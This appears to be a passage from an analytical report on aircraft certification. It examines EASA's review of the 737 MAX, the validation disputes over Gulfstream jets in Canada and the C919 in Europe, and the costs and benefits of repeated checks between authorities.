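On 1 April 2019, EASA wrote to the FAA and set four conditions for the MAX to fly in Europe again. EASA would approve Boeing's design changes itself, delegating none of that work to the FAA, and would complete its own, broader review of the design. Flight crews had to be adequately trained, and the causes of the two accidents had to be sufficiently understood.

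The first two conditions removed much of the reliance the agreement normally provides. To approve the changes, EASA audited Boeing and Collins Aerospace, which supplied the flight control computer, and studied the new safety analyses. In the redesigned system, the software compares the two vanes' readings, and a monitor stops any unintended nose-down movement that the crew could not easily correct by hand. No single failure, including a failed vane, can now cause the kind of runaway seen in the accidents.

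The broader review covered the autopilot, displays, alerts, air data and Boeing's assumptions about pilots, to check whether the weaknesses behind MCAS existed elsewhere. An examination of failures that could affect several parts of the flight controls at once led to the most serious discovery, that damage to one bundle of wires between the cockpit and the tail could move the stabiliser without a command. Boeing had not separated the wires as the rules required, and had to do so before the aircraft could return to service.

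This fault was separate from the MCAS software, so repairing MCAS alone would have left it in place. MCAS's obscurity also does little to explain why the fault was missed, since EASA had picked out the wiring rules as a subject in the original validation. Listing the subject did not ensure that anyone would find the fault, though EASA may never have looked at that particular bundle.

Something similar happened with unreliable airspeed, another subject on the original list. A failed vane eventually leads the crew to the unreliable airspeed checklist. Simulator tests in the new review showed that the original checklist created an excessive workload, and Boeing rewrote it. The new version lets pilots silence a false stick shaker by pulling a circuit breaker.

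Other results were less dramatic:

- When EASA's pilots flew combinations of failures in a simulator, some results differed from those Boeing had recorded as expected. EASA found no unsafe condition in these cases, but it judged that Boeing had given far too little attention to human factors.
- Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise an autopilot problem near the ground within half a second. EASA did not find the evidence sufficient and used one second, which changed the lowest height at which crews may use the autopilot.
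- EASA prohibited a type of approach that requires especially precise navigation, because Boeing had not tested it with the relevant sensor failures and EASA's own simulator tests did not fully support it.
- In six sets of hazard assessments, EASA found no potentially unsafe condition but enough shortcomings to make it doubt that Boeing had followed normal practice.

EASA concluded that the problems behind MCAS were not an isolated case in Boeing's working methods. On the aircraft itself, it found only a few unsafe items, which it dealt with through repairs and operating limits. EASA's work took more than 20 months.

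EASA calls its review fully independent, and its judgements probably were, but it relied on others for some of the evidence. It used Boeing's data and an engineering simulator at Boeing, and it coordinated with the FAA, Transport Canada and Brazil's ANAC throughout. During the pandemic EASA's pilots could not get enough time on the simulator, so for one failure case EASA relied partly on tests by the other three authorities and planned to finish its own later.

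### When each authority cleared the aircraft

The authorities grounded the MAX within three days of each other and cleared it over a period of more than a year.

| Country or region | Aircraft cleared | Days after the US |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 November 2020 | 0 |
| Brazil | 25 November 2020 | 7 |
| Canada | 20 January 2021 | 63 |
| European Union | 27 January 2021 | 70 |
| China | 2 December 2021 | 379 |

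Brazil's quick decision was close to ordinary recognition. ANAC had taken part in the joint work and saw little need for more. Canada and the EU had also taken part but added requirements of their own. EASA's directive called for new software, rewiring, revised manuals, a one-time training exercise for every crew, a test of the sensors and a flight without passengers before each aircraft returned to service. The FAA required much of this too, but it did not impose EASA's ban on precision approaches or give pilots the option of pulling the stick shaker's circuit breaker.

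China was the first to ground the aircraft and the last of the five to clear it. Its aviation authority does not belong to the Certification Management Team, so it had less access to the shared work. Relations between Beijing and Washington were also poor. We cannot tell from the dates alone whether China cleared the aircraft late because of caution or politics. Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with the MAX until January 2023, more than a year after the clearance.

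In 2019 Patrick Ky, then EASA's executive director, predicted that other authorities would want a second opinion after an FAA approval, which they had not wanted a year earlier, and that the worldwide hierarchy among authorities would change. The clearance dates partly support his prediction. Canada and the EU did seek a second opinion, and took about two months longer than the FAA to clear the aircraft. But all five authorities accepted the same basic repair, and none asked Boeing to remove MCAS or to certify the aircraft as a new type.

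### The sensor improvement and the 737-10 in late 2026

EASA was willing to let the aircraft fly again before every weakness was fixed. The redesigned MCAS was safe with one failed vane, but such a failure would still give the crew a heavy workload. EASA therefore agreed with Boeing on a longer-term improvement to the angle-of-attack system. Boeing would build it into the largest version, the 737-10, from the start of production and retrofit it to the aircraft already in service.

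The result is a set of five software monitors. Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026) explains that they check whether each vane behaves as expected for the phase of flight. At liftoff, for example, a working vane briefly reads high, then returns to nearly zero once the aircraft gains speed. A vane hit by a bird may jump to a very high value and lose the electric current that keeps it free of ice. If a vane fails a check, the software blocks its data or substitutes a default value, and the pilots see which vane has failed.

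Boeing also added a switch for turning off the stick shaker. Canada had required one when it considered the MAX's return to service, because the constant noise and vibration made it harder for pilots to fly safely. If a fault got past the monitors, pilots could silence the shaker while they worked through their checklists.

Boeing's engineers searched several million flight records from the MAX and the previous 737 and concluded that the monitors would have caught every vane failure in them. This is good evidence about known kinds of failure, but the manufacturer ran the test, and past cases are weaker evidence about a vane that fails in a new way.

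Congress wrote the improvement into US law in a 2022 amendment. According to FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025), the amendment sets two deadlines that run from the approval of the 737-10. One year after approval, the FAA may no longer issue a first airworthiness certificate for any MAX unless it has the new sensor system and a way to switch off the stall and overspeed warnings. Three years after approval, no MAX may operate without them. The FAA plans to monitor the retrofit of aircraft on the US register.

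The FAA approved the 737-10 on 20 October 2026. *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) gives the resulting deadlines for the improvement as October 2027 for new aircraft and October 2029 for existing ones. A MAX could therefore still fly under US rules without the improvement almost nine years after EASA and Boeing agreed on it. Boeing expects to deliver the first 737-10s in 2027, according to *U.S. aviation regulator approves long-delayed 737 Max 10 for service* (Associated Press, 2026).

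Canada and the EU had not yet validated the 737 MAX 10 at the start of December 2026. Johnsson and Slutsken (2026) reported in *Canada closes in on final approvals for first Boeing 737 Max 10* that Transport Canada had recently flown its own tests near Seattle and expected to finish in early 2027 if the aircraft met all Canadian requirements. EASA was also in the final stages. In 2021 it had deferred several checks to this validation, including checks on promised updates to old safety assessments and to the way Boeing analyses failures. EASA can now see whether Boeing kept those promises before it issues a certificate, when it has much more leverage than it would after delivery.

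The FAA has also taken more of the work back from Boeing. When it approved the smaller 737-7 in August 2026, the FAA (2026) stated that it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, system safety assessments, human factors and other novel or critical areas. The agency still delegates work to Boeing, however. In 2019 it stopped Boeing's staff from issuing airworthiness certificates for individual MAX aircraft, but in May 2025 it renewed the company's delegated authority for three years, and it has announced that it has since let Boeing resume issuing certificates for new aircraft.

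### Would today's criteria catch MCAS?

If Boeing applied now with the original 737-8 and described MCAS exactly as it did then, the "significant" engine change alone would make the project Non-Basic. EASA would therefore have the right to look at the aircraft, as it did in 2012.

Getting someone to look at MCAS is harder. EASA's work plan would have to stay within the criteria that made the project Non-Basic. EASA could argue that MCAS falls within the engine change, because the aircraft needed it only after the engines and other parts changed. That argument is sound, but EASA could make it only if it knew what MCAS was for.

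Most of the other criteria would miss MCAS. It used a flight control computer, a moving stabiliser and a pair of vanes, all familiar equipment, so the FAA could truthfully have told EASA that it contained no new technology. Boeing used established methods and the usual assumptions about pilots to show compliance. The criterion on directives would not have caught the first version, because there was no directive on the subject before the first crash. There is one now because EASA grounded the aircraft on its own initiative, so a later change to MCAS that affected that directive would be Non-Basic.

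The criterion that fits best is the one for existing technology used in a way that calls the principles behind it into question. A trim function that could act repeatedly at low speed on one sensor reading surely qualifies. But Boeing and the FAA would decide whether the criterion applied, and neither would have had an obvious reason to say it did. Boeing had rated the failure as only "major", and the FAA did not fully know how the function had changed.

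Pilot training is also among the criteria, and because EASA evaluates it itself, it gives EASA another chance to find an unsafe function. An evaluator who asked what pilots needed to know about every new automatic function might have found MCAS. In the original project, however, the FAA's training board had the same job and worked from a draft manual that no longer described MCAS. EASA's evaluators would need a complete list of differences between the old aircraft and the new one, and Boeing would have to supply it.

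A safety emphasis item could work even if nobody recognised MCAS as novel or dangerous. If EASA listed every function that moves a flight control without a pilot's command, the FAA would only have to notice that MCAS does this. The more an item depends on facts about the design rather than opinions about its importance, the less a mistaken safety assessment can undermine it. But such a broad item would also cover many harmless functions, and both authorities want to shorten their lists.

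The criteria would therefore probably miss MCAS as it was presented to the authorities, though they would probably catch it if Boeing had described it accurately. The stronger protection today comes from changes at the FAA, which is now legally required to review assumptions about pilots, where the error in the MCAS assessment lay, and is more closely involved in flight controls. EASA has also returned to closer scrutiny, but this depends on its choices within technical validation, and future managers with more confidence in the FAA could choose differently under the same criteria.

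## When an authority withholds recognition: Gulfstream in Canada and the C919 in Europe

After the 737 MAX accidents, EASA withheld recognition for safety reasons and explained them at length. Such reasons are harder to judge when the importing country builds a competing aircraft. Canada's Bombardier makes large business jets that compete with those of the American company Gulfstream. In the EU, Airbus makes the A320, which competes with the C919, an airliner built by the state-owned Commercial Aircraft Corporation of China (Comac). Canada took years to approve Gulfstream's jets, and the EU has not yet approved the C919. In 2026 the United States responded by threatening Bombardier's approvals, and China reportedly held up Airbus deliveries.

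An authority withholds recognition when it does not give legal effect to another authority's finding. It can do this in four ways:

- Refusal is a decision that the design does not meet the importing authority's requirements.
- Delay leaves the application open. The manufacturer still cannot sell the aircraft for registration in that country, but it has no decision to appeal and may never learn the reason.
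- Conditional approval is a certificate with limits, for example on how long it lasts or which individual aircraft it covers.
- Withdrawal takes away recognition that the authority has already given, as when the EU suspended the 737 MAX in 2019.

Lampert and Shepardson (2026) point out in *Transport Canada certifies Gulfstream G700 and G800 jets after Trump spat* that an importing country may refuse to validate a design or ask for more data. Transport Canada was still reviewing Gulfstream's applications when President Donald Trump accused Canada of refusing to certify the company's jets, so this was a delay rather than a refusal.

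### Gulfstream's wait in Canada

The dispute concerned the G500, G600, G700 and G800, which Gulfstream designed as a family with similar cockpits and electronic flight controls. Gulfstream applied to certify the G500 in the United States and the EU on the same day in 2013. The FAA approved it on 20 July 2018 and EASA on 11 October 2019, according to a data sheet from the UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA). Canada approved the G500 in February 2026, more than seven years after the FAA.

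The news service ch-aviation reported that the Canadian process had begun only about six years earlier. EASA also took six years, but it worked alongside the FAA while Gulfstream was still finishing the aircraft. Transport Canada started with a jet the FAA had already approved, which should have shortened its work.

The wait for the two newer models was less unusual. The FAA and EASA approved the G700 in 2024 and the G800 in 2025, according to Le Journal de l'Aviation's *Transport Canada validates Gulfstream G500, G600, G700 and G800 certifications* (2026). Canada began reviewing both in 2024 and finished in February 2026. The UK CAA's *Type-Certificate Data Sheet UK.TC.A.00038 for Gulfstream GVI* (2026) shows that Britain was quicker with the G700 but did not add the G800 to its data sheet until 27 March 2026, a month after Canada's approval.

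### The open question of ice in the fuel

The G700 and G800 also had an unresolved safety question about ice in their fuel. Jet fuel carries small amounts of water, which can freeze in flight and restrict the flow of fuel to the engines. In October 2023 Gulfstream asked the FAA for a three-year exemption from some of the rules on this hazard, so that it could develop a full-scale test of the fuel system. It argued that earlier models with similar fuel systems had flown more than 750,000 hours without any loss of thrust that could be traced to ice.

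The FAA granted the exemption in January 2024. JustHelicopters' *FAA extends Gulfstream G700, G800 fuel icing exemption through 2026* reports that Gulfstream had to complete the tests by the end of June 2026 and submit instructions for modifying aircraft already in service by the end of September. After 31 December 2026 neither model may fly unless its design fully complies. The FAA had published a summary of the request and received no comments from Transport Canada or anyone else.

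The FAA granted the exemption for both models in 2024 and certified the G800 in 2025, although news reports often say that both received conditional certificates in 2024.

The exemption gives Canada a plausible technical reason for waiting. Niles suggested this reason in *Fuel Icing Issue May Be Stalling G700/800 Canadian Certification*, shortly after Trump's threat, and ch-aviation described the Canadian review as pending completion of the ice tests. Transport Canada never publicly confirmed it. The exemption did not cover the G500 and G600, so it could not explain their delay.

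By early December 2026, neither the FAA nor Gulfstream appeared to have announced that the two models complied or that the FAA had extended the exemption, though the FAA may have accepted the tests without publicity. Gulfstream's president, Mark Burns, speaking about certification in Washington on 19 November, praised the G800 project as more collaborative and more focused on high-risk issues than earlier ones, according to AIN's *Gulfstream’s Mark Burns Pushes for Evolving Aircraft Certification Process* (2026). Unless the FAA has accepted the design or extended the exemption by 1 January 2027, owners will have to stop flying both models that day. The FAA required Gulfstream to make the limit part of the approved design, so the limit should apply to exported aircraft too.

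### Trump's threat and Canada's approvals

On 29 January 2026 Trump wrote on social media that Canada had "wrongfully, illegally and steadfastly refused" to certify the four models, and that this amounted to a ban on selling them there. He said the United States would decertify Bombardier's Global Express jets and all other aircraft made in Canada until Canada approved them. He also threatened a 50% tariff on Canadian aircraft. The White House said the next day that decertification would not apply retroactively, which suggests aircraft already flying in the United States would have kept their approvals.

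The FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, supported the complaint in more measured terms. On 2 February, according to Bloomberg's *FAA Backs Trump’s Attacks on Canada Over Airplane Certifications* (2026), he questioned whether other countries put as many resources into validating American products as the FAA puts into theirs, and asked for "a level playing field". His point about staffing is reasonable, because a manufacturer can lose years of sales if the importing authority assigns too few engineers to its application. But an authority can devote equal resources to a design and still find that it falls short. Bedford's argument is about how fairly the two authorities treat each other's industries, and does not bear on whether a G500 meets Canadian requirements.

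Bedford soon said that he thought the matter was resolved and that Canada would announce approvals "delayed for years". Transport Canada approved the G500 and G600 on 15 February, according to its *Type Certificate Data Sheet A-287* (2026). On 20 February, the Canadian government was still discussing the other two models with the FAA, Morrison (2026) reported for The Canadian Press. Transport Canada approved them on 23 February, 25 days after the threat.

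The approvals were narrow. For the G500 and G600, Transport Canada adopted most of the FAA's certification basis but left out two items and added Canadian requirements, nine for the G500 and eight for the G600. These cover subjects such as stall warning, the fuel system, flap controls and operation after long parking in severe cold. The certificate covered only three aircraft, two G500s and one G600. Transport Canada has to review the configuration and manuals of any other aircraft before adding it, and later FAA revisions to the design data do not automatically apply in Canada.

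In *Canada Certifies G500, G600 With 'Additional Requirements'*, Niles took the added requirements to be areas where the aircraft "apparently came up short", though he was unsure whether Gulfstream had already dealt with them. But authorities routinely add requirements of their own, and the presence of a requirement in a certification basis does not show that the design failed to meet it.

In a statement to AvBrief, reported in *Canada Certifies Gulfstream G700, G800*, Transport Canada said it applies Canadian requirements uniformly to foreign and domestic aircraft. It said some of these requirements, such as a freezing-rain test on emergency exit doors, reflect the climate. It described validation as an independent check on safety-critical items that all major authorities perform. It also said the certificates listed the aircraft then being exported to Canada, and that it would add others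 as Gulfstream sold them. Transport Canada gave no reason in the statement for the long wait.

Transport Minister Steven MacKinnon denied that political pressure had decided the outcome. "There were applications in," he told reporters, according to The Deep Dive's *Canada Certifies Gulfstream G700 and G800 Jets, Closing Aviation Dispute With Washington*. Bombardier's chief executive, Éric Martel, said the issue was between Transport Canada, the FAA and Gulfstream, and that his company was delivering aircraft in the United States as usual.

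### Whether a government may "decertify" for trade reasons

The United States never carried out the threat, so no court ruled on it. John Gradek, who teaches aviation management at McGill University, told reporters that decertifying aircraft for trade reasons would be unprecedented (Newsday, 2026). Other experts doubted that a president could decertify them, since the FAA normally makes that decision.

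The law depends partly on where an aircraft is registered. When a Canadian-registered Bombardier flies to New York, Article 33 of the Chicago Convention protects its Canadian certificate of airworthiness, with no exception for trade disputes.

An American-registered Bombardier flies under a US type certificate, which the FAA issued after validating the Canadian one. Section 44709 of Title 49 of the US Code allows the FAA to revoke a certificate if it investigates and decides that safety and the public interest require it. The holder can appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board. A complaint about how Canada treats Gulfstream is not evidence that a Bombardier is unsafe, so a revocation on that ground would probably be overturned on appeal.

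The same problem would arise if the measure applied only to new aircraft. Under section 44704, the FAA must issue a certificate of airworthiness to an aircraft that conforms to its type certificate and is in a condition to fly safely. As long as Bombardier's type certificates remained valid, the FAA would have no obvious legal ground for refusing to certify a newly built jet that met both conditions.

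The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade also forbids members to apply technical rules or approval procedures in ways that create unnecessary obstacles to trade. Its examples of legitimate reasons for such rules include safety but not retaliation. Members must complete their checks as quickly as possible and must not put foreign products behind similar domestic ones. A deliberate delay by Canada, the EU or China would therefore be a breach too, but it would be much harder to prove than an openly announced withdrawal, because a slow review looks much the same from outside whatever the motive.

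A government that wants to retaliate has more defensible options. It can impose tariffs within its trade laws, or give notice and leave a bilateral airworthiness agreement. Leaving would make it harder for the FAA to rely on Canadian findings for future Bombardier aircraft, but would not by itself cancel the certificates the FAA had already issued.

### The C919's long validation

China's aviation authority issued the C919's type certificate in September 2022, and the aircraft began carrying passengers in May 2023. Comac had applied for European approval in 2019, but the pandemic interrupted the work. Comac restarted the application in November 2023 and asked EASA to finish by 2026, according to Fortune (2024). EASA's acting head, Luc Tytgat, said the aircraft was too new to the agency to know how difficult the validation would be. EASA first had to learn how the aircraft had changed since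 the interruption.

EASA's test pilots were flying the C919 in Shanghai by January 2026. In July, two unnamed sources said that the pilots had found "no major hardware risks" and that the flights were nearly finished. Chen (2026), in *EU test pilots find ‘no major hardware risks’ with China’s C919 jet*, reported that the pilots had pushed the aircraft to extremes, including deliberate stalls, and compared the data with the certification requirements. Flight tests are part of the third of four steps in EASA's process, and the sources warned that approval was not imminent.

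This is encouraging for Comac, but it is second-hand, as EASA has not published a finding. The phrase "hardware risks" also leaves out software and the analysis of how systems fail, the areas where the authorities missed the problems with MCAS on the 737 MAX. Information on how the C919 ages is only starting to arrive, because the first aircraft began their first deep maintenance checks around June 2026.

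EASA had still not validated the C919 in late November 2026. *Beyond Western Validation* (Wu, 2026), an analysis for the consultancy Tianlux, describes Western approval as taking several years. EASA is therefore very unlikely to meet Comac's request for completion by 2026.

The C919 can already fly abroad under Chinese registration. It made its first scheduled international flight, from Beijing to Mongolia, in August 2026 (Euronews, *China's C919 makes first international flight*, 2026). Article 33 covers such flights, but a foreign airline that wants to register its own C919 needs its national authority to accept the design.

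Some Asian countries have accepted Comac's smaller C909 without waiting for Europe. Airlines in Indonesia, Laos and Vietnam operate nine, according to Wu, and Air Cambodia signed an agreement for 20 in July 2026. Malaysia Airlines is more cautious about the C919. Bryan Foong, who runs the airline business of its parent company, calls Western certification the "preferred milestone" before considering the aircraft, possibly in 2035 or later. Interviewed in Chen (2026), *China's C919 on Malaysia Airlines' radar*, he explained that Malaysia and the countries his airline flies to would have to accept the certificate, and that many countries rely on the assessments of EASA and the FAA. European approval would therefore also help Comac sell outside Europe, because it would spare many smaller authorities an examination that they may lack the engineers to carry out.

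China has a reason to press EASA because so much depends on it. In the first quarter of 2026, China held up about 20 finished Airbus jets by delaying the final approval they needed to enter service there. Airbus attributed the hold-up to an "administrative topic" and said in April that it was resolved. In May, Bloomberg reported that China's authority had been signalling impatience over the C919. Reuters could not verify this at first, but *Airbus delivered 81 jets in May after China logjam eases* (2026) reports that two people familiar with the matter later told Reuters the hold-up appeared to be a way to pressure European regulators. China has not publicly confirmed this motive. EASA said its work on the C919 was progressing with the "full cooperation" of the Chinese authorities and Comac.

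### Telling a safety objection from a trade one

Outsiders cannot observe an authority's motives, and an authority can have a genuine safety concern and a commercial interest at the same time. The existence of a domestic rival does not show that an objection is commercial, because Canada would have Bombardier and the EU would have Airbus even if their doubts were sincere. An authority's actions are better evidence, so the table compares the two slow reviews and the two responses to them against five signs of a safety objection.

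| Sign of a safety objection | Canada's review of Gulfstream | US threat to Bombardier | EU review of the C919 | China's reported hold on Airbus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It concerns the aircraft being held back | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| The authority names a requirement or missing test | Not as a reason for the delay | No | Not publicly | No |
| It treats domestic designs the same way | Canada says so | No | No evidence of unequal treatment | No evidence that it does |
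| Other authorities share the concern | On ice, the FAA did | No | No comparable authority has approved the aircraft | No |
| It ends when the evidence arrives | Unclear | No, it depended on Gulfstream's approval | Not yet known | Unknown |

Trump linked Bombardier's approvals to Gulfstream's and alleged no defect in any Canadian aircraft, so the threat was a trade measure. China's hold-up was probably a trade measure too, if the sources are right about the motive. Washington presented its threat as a response to unfair treatment, and Beijing may see its hold-up the same way. But even a justified grievance about a slow review is no reason to think an unrelated aircraft is unsafe.

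Canada's review is harder to classify. The US case is strongest for the G500 and G600, which flew for years with American and European approval while Canada gave no reason for holding them back. The timing also suggests the threat had an effect. If Canada was waiting for the ice tests on the G700 and G800, it is odd that it approved both in February, months before the tests were due. Gulfstream may have supplied enough evidence by then, or Canada may have decided to rely on the FAA's deadline, but neither explanation is public.

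The paperwork partly supports Canada's version. The data sheet for the G500 and G600 relies on an FAA document dated 17 December 2025, and the number of a Canadian publication for the G500 suggests that it also dates from 2025. Transport Canada therefore seems to have been working on the certificate before Trump's post. Most likely, the review was real but had low priority, and the threat made Canada finish it sooner. The public record does not show whether it had low priority because of a staff shortage or because of Bombardier.

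EASA's review of the C919 looks more like a safety review. Comac restarted its application three years ago. EASA took twice as long over the G500, although it was working alongside the FAA on an aircraft still in development. The C919 is a large new airliner from a manufacturer EASA knows much less well. EASA has also sent its pilots to fly it. China's complaint would be stronger if EASA finished its tests and then left the application open without telling Comac what it still had to do, or if EASA demanded something of Comac that it had not demanded of Airbus.

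Retaliation makes these judgements harder for everyone else. Canada's approval of the G700 would normally be good evidence to a third country that a second competent authority had examined the aircraft and was satisfied with it. The evidence is weaker because the approval came 25 days after a threat, even if Transport Canada's engineers did their work properly. A European certificate for the C919 would raise the same doubt if it followed another hold-up of Airbus deliveries, which would make it less useful to Comac.

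## Repeated checks: what they cost, what they catch and when authorities stop

Transport Canada re-examined Gulfstream jets that the FAA had already approved, and EASA is now re-examining the C919. A repeated check is useful if it has a real chance of catching a dangerous flaw that the first authority missed. It is wasteful if the first finding was almost certainly right, or if the second authority would make the same mistake. A single case rarely shows whether the check was useful, because the second authority usually finds nothing either way.

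### Hours, fees and delays

The US–EU procedures, agreed by the FAA and EASA, require the importing authority to count the projects it receives in each category and record how long each takes from application to approval. For Non-Basic projects, it also records the hours its staff worked, measured against a baseline that both authorities accept. For new aircraft types, it adds the hours its pilots flew and the number of new issues it formally raised. The Certification Oversight Board reviews the figures every year. Their stated purpose is to reduce the importing authority's involvement.

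Neither authority appears to have published the results. Even if published, they would be a poor measure of the benefits, because nobody has to count the faults that the second check found. The number of new issues is the closest substitute, but the manufacturer may resolve an issue by answering a question, without changing the aircraft.

Most of the public evidence comes from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Aviation Certification* (2024) counted almost 4,000 applications by US companies for foreign validation from 2019 to 2021. The FAA validated about 1,000 foreign products and modifications in the same period. All 14 manufacturers and trade groups that GAO interviewed said validation times had become unpredictable. Twelve said other authorities trusted the FAA less after the 737 MAX accidents, and thirteen said US and foreign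 rules had diverged.

These parties have a stake in the issue, and EASA and the Chinese and British authorities declined to take part. FAA officials had also noticed more requests for data and tests, but the FAA's systems did not count them, so the size of the increase was unknown.

Fees are a poor guide to how much work an authority does. *Aviation Certification* (Dillingham 2015), GAO testimony to the US Senate, reported that EASA charged up to 95% as much to validate a US product as to certify a similar European one. FAA officials thought a validation should take roughly 20% of the work of an original certification. For the small R66 helicopter, Robinson reportedly paid EASA about $1 million, Russia $178,000, Canada about $80,000 and Argentina $2,709. Robinson said Canada's team was about as large as EASA's and its review about as deep. If that is right, most of the gap between EASA's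 fee and Canada's reflects how the authorities are funded. EASA depends heavily on fees, and the FAA charges none for validation.

EASA's fees changed in January 2026 under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2347* (2025). The standard fee to certify an airliner of 55 to 150 tonnes, the class of the 737 and the A320, is about €2.4 million for the first 12 months. After that, the applicant pays the same rate by the day until EASA finishes, so a slow review costs the applicant more even if the authority caused the delay. For the lightest aeroplanes, the annual fee is €7,440. Under the regulation, validation fees should be adjusted because EASA can rely partly on the other authority's work.

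Delay can cost far more than the fee. The General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA), an industry group arguing for faster certification, says one of its members calculated that a delay to a major certification project cost it about $10 million a month. That figure covers certification in general. A company waiting only for a foreign validation can already deliver aircraft at home, so it should lose less. GAO describes one manufacturer that applied to the FAA and a foreign authority in 2012. The FAA approved the aircraft in 2018, and the other authority took 15 months longer. The company blamed staff turnover and disagreements over the meaning of identical rules, and it had to pay penalties for late deliveries.

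Some requests that companies regard as wasteful help authorities learn. Eleven of the 14 companies told GAO that authorities were asking for information in order to learn about complex technology. This may not catch any flaws in the aircraft under review, but the knowledge can help the importing country judge the aircraft's later faults and repairs. Such requests are harder to justify if the authority could learn the same thing from a training course, or if the information might reach a competing manufacturer, a worry several companies had about China.

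Duplication takes engineers away from other safety work. GAO's *Aircraft Certification* (1992) made this point when the FAA and its European counterparts were still repeating much of each other's work. More recently, two authorities told GAO that they often had more validation applications than they could review at once. The EU's new fee rules let EASA delay starting work on an application when the agency is exceptionally busy, and safety relevance is one of the factors EASA must consider.

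### A worked example

If the first authority has a 10% chance of missing each dangerous flaw in the designs it examines, about 100 of every 1,000 such flaws would get through. An equally good second authority would also miss one in ten of the flaws in the features it checks. The number of flaws left after both checks depends on which features the second authority examines.

| What the second authority examines | Probability that a flaw survives | Flaws left out of 1,000 |
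|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1 | 100 |
| Everything, independently | 0.01 | 10 |
| 20% of the features the first authority got wrong | 0.082 | 82 |
| A random 30% of all features | 0.073 | 73 |

In the third row, the second authority looks at 20 of the 100 missed flaws and catches 18 of them, which leaves 82. In the fourth row, it happens to look at 30 and catches 27. In general, if it looks at a share *s* of the missed flaws, the probability that a flaw gets past both authorities is 0.1 × (1 − 0.9*s*).

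A targeted check can catch fewer flaws than a random one if the second authority chooses its targets on the first one's advice. A flaw that the first authority missed may well be in a feature it considered unremarkable, as with MCAS, so the features it recommends checking can contain fewer of these flaws than a random selection would. In the example, the 30% of the design examined on the first authority's advice might contain only 20% of the missed flaws, whereas a random 30% would contain 30% of them on average.

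Authorities should still target some of their checks. The advice is often good, since mistakes probably cluster in new technology and in how pilots interact with it. The safety emphasis items also come from the importing authority's own experience, and a targeted check can concentrate on the flaws that would kill people. But a small random check would be a sensible addition. If the second authority also examined a random tenth of what it had planned to skip, it would do about a quarter more work and reduce the 82 remaining flaws to about 75.

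The figure of 10 flaws in the second row assumes that the two authorities make mistakes independently. Independence is hard to achieve if both read the same test reports and make the same assumptions about pilots. If the second authority overlooked half of the flaws that the first missed, re-examining the whole design would leave 50 flaws. If it overlooked all of them, the re-examination would catch nothing and 100 would remain.

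The second check might also change how carefully the first authority works. If the first authority relaxes because someone else will look, and its miss rate rises from 0.1 to more than about 0.122, more flaws remain after the 20% check than if there had been no second check. But engineers may instead be more careful when they know that outsiders will read their files.

All these probabilities are invented. To estimate the real ones, authorities would have to record which flaws only the second check found and how serious they were. The known evidence is mostly individual cases, such as the wiring fault that EASA found in its special review of the 737 MAX.

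The FAA's new targets do not fill this gap. After GAO's report, the FAA decided that 80% of Basic validations should finish on time and that, within five years, half of Non-Basic ones should use a work plan. By February 2026, according to GAO, the FAA was collecting the data for these targets but had not yet shown that it could use them to assess the whole process. The targets should make validation more predictable for manufacturers, but an authority could meet both without catching any flaws.

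### Audits, information exchange and observers

If authorities check each other's findings less, they need another way to tell whether their confidence in each other is still justified. The FAA and EASA use three methods.

The first is a desktop audit, in which the importing authority selects some finished projects and reads the files in its own offices. For Basic projects, it checks whether the certificating authority classified them correctly. For approvals that it accepts without an application, it gets a yearly list from the certificating authority and picks a sample. It can follow up with a visit if the files give it reason to. The authorities also sample each other's oversight of factories and the programmes that set scheduled maintenance.

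The FAA and EASA also exchange information about their standards and the results of their own quality checks, and they are supposed to raise concerns early and agree on what to do about them. If the Certification Oversight Board thinks it necessary, each can send observers to the other's internal quality audits. The FAA can also observe the inspections EASA uses to check that national authorities in Europe apply the rules consistently.

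These arrangements were slow to start. Aviation Today reported in 2017 that the revised procedures included a sampling system. FAA officials interviewed for GAO's 2024 report said that the FAA and its partners were still in the early stages of implementing the audits and exchanges.

After an audit, the authorities can change the procedures, update the safety emphasis items or train their staff. They should not normally question a certificate that the importing authority has already issued, unless there is an unsafe condition or a failure to meet the environmental requirements. For example, if an audit shows that a sound modification should have been classified as Non-Basic, the modification stays approved and the authorities try to classify the next one correctly.

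There are good reasons for this limit. A wrong classification is a mistake about who should have examined a design, and does not show that the design is dangerous. Airlines rely on certificates when they buy aircraft and modifications, and they could not plan if a paperwork error might cancel a certificate years later. If every approval stayed open to challenge, streamlined validation would become technical validation done after the sale, and the certificating authority would have a reason to share its files less openly. When there is a real danger, the importing authority can still issue an airworthiness directive.

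The drawback of this limit is that a design will normally keep its certificate if it breaks an airworthiness rule without being clearly unsafe, whereas it may lose its certificate for breaking a noise rule. And a desktop audit can find only what is in the file, so it might well have missed MCAS too.

### The simplified process for low-risk aircraft

The FAA and EASA have come closest to stopping repeated checks on whole aircraft with small, conventional designs. Daeschler's letter of 28 October 2024 put a simplified process into effect, and the two authorities issued a revised version of its annex on 25 February 2026. It covers:

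- ordinary gliders, and hot-air and gas balloons below a size limit;
- small aeroplanes, unless they fly above 25,000 feet or faster than set speed limits;
- small helicopters with one main rotor and one system, such as a tail rotor, to stop the body spinning.

"Conventional" means similar to aircraft that both authorities have already approved, by methods that both accept. The process excludes aircraft with electric or hybrid propulsion and aircraft that spread their thrust over many motors or propellers. If the certificating authority is unsure, it must consult the other one.

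The certificating authority checks the aircraft against both authorities' requirements. The importing authority reviews only the flight manual, the maintenance instructions and the noise and emissions data, even if the design involves a safety emphasis item, and has two months to comment. It also deals with any new special condition or new method of showing compliance. The importing authority issues its own type certificate once the certificating authority has confirmed that the aircraft complies and that it has acted on the comments.

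The authorities regard this as an intermediate step. After two years, the importing authority should stop routinely reviewing the manuals if the certificating authority has dealt with its concerns. In the meantime, both sides record their comments, EASA trains its staff in the FAA's requirements for manuals, and the two authorities hold a workshop every year. The next step would be automatic acceptance of low-risk aircraft, which would require the United States and the EU to revise the bilateral agreement as well as the procedures, mainly because of noise and emissions.

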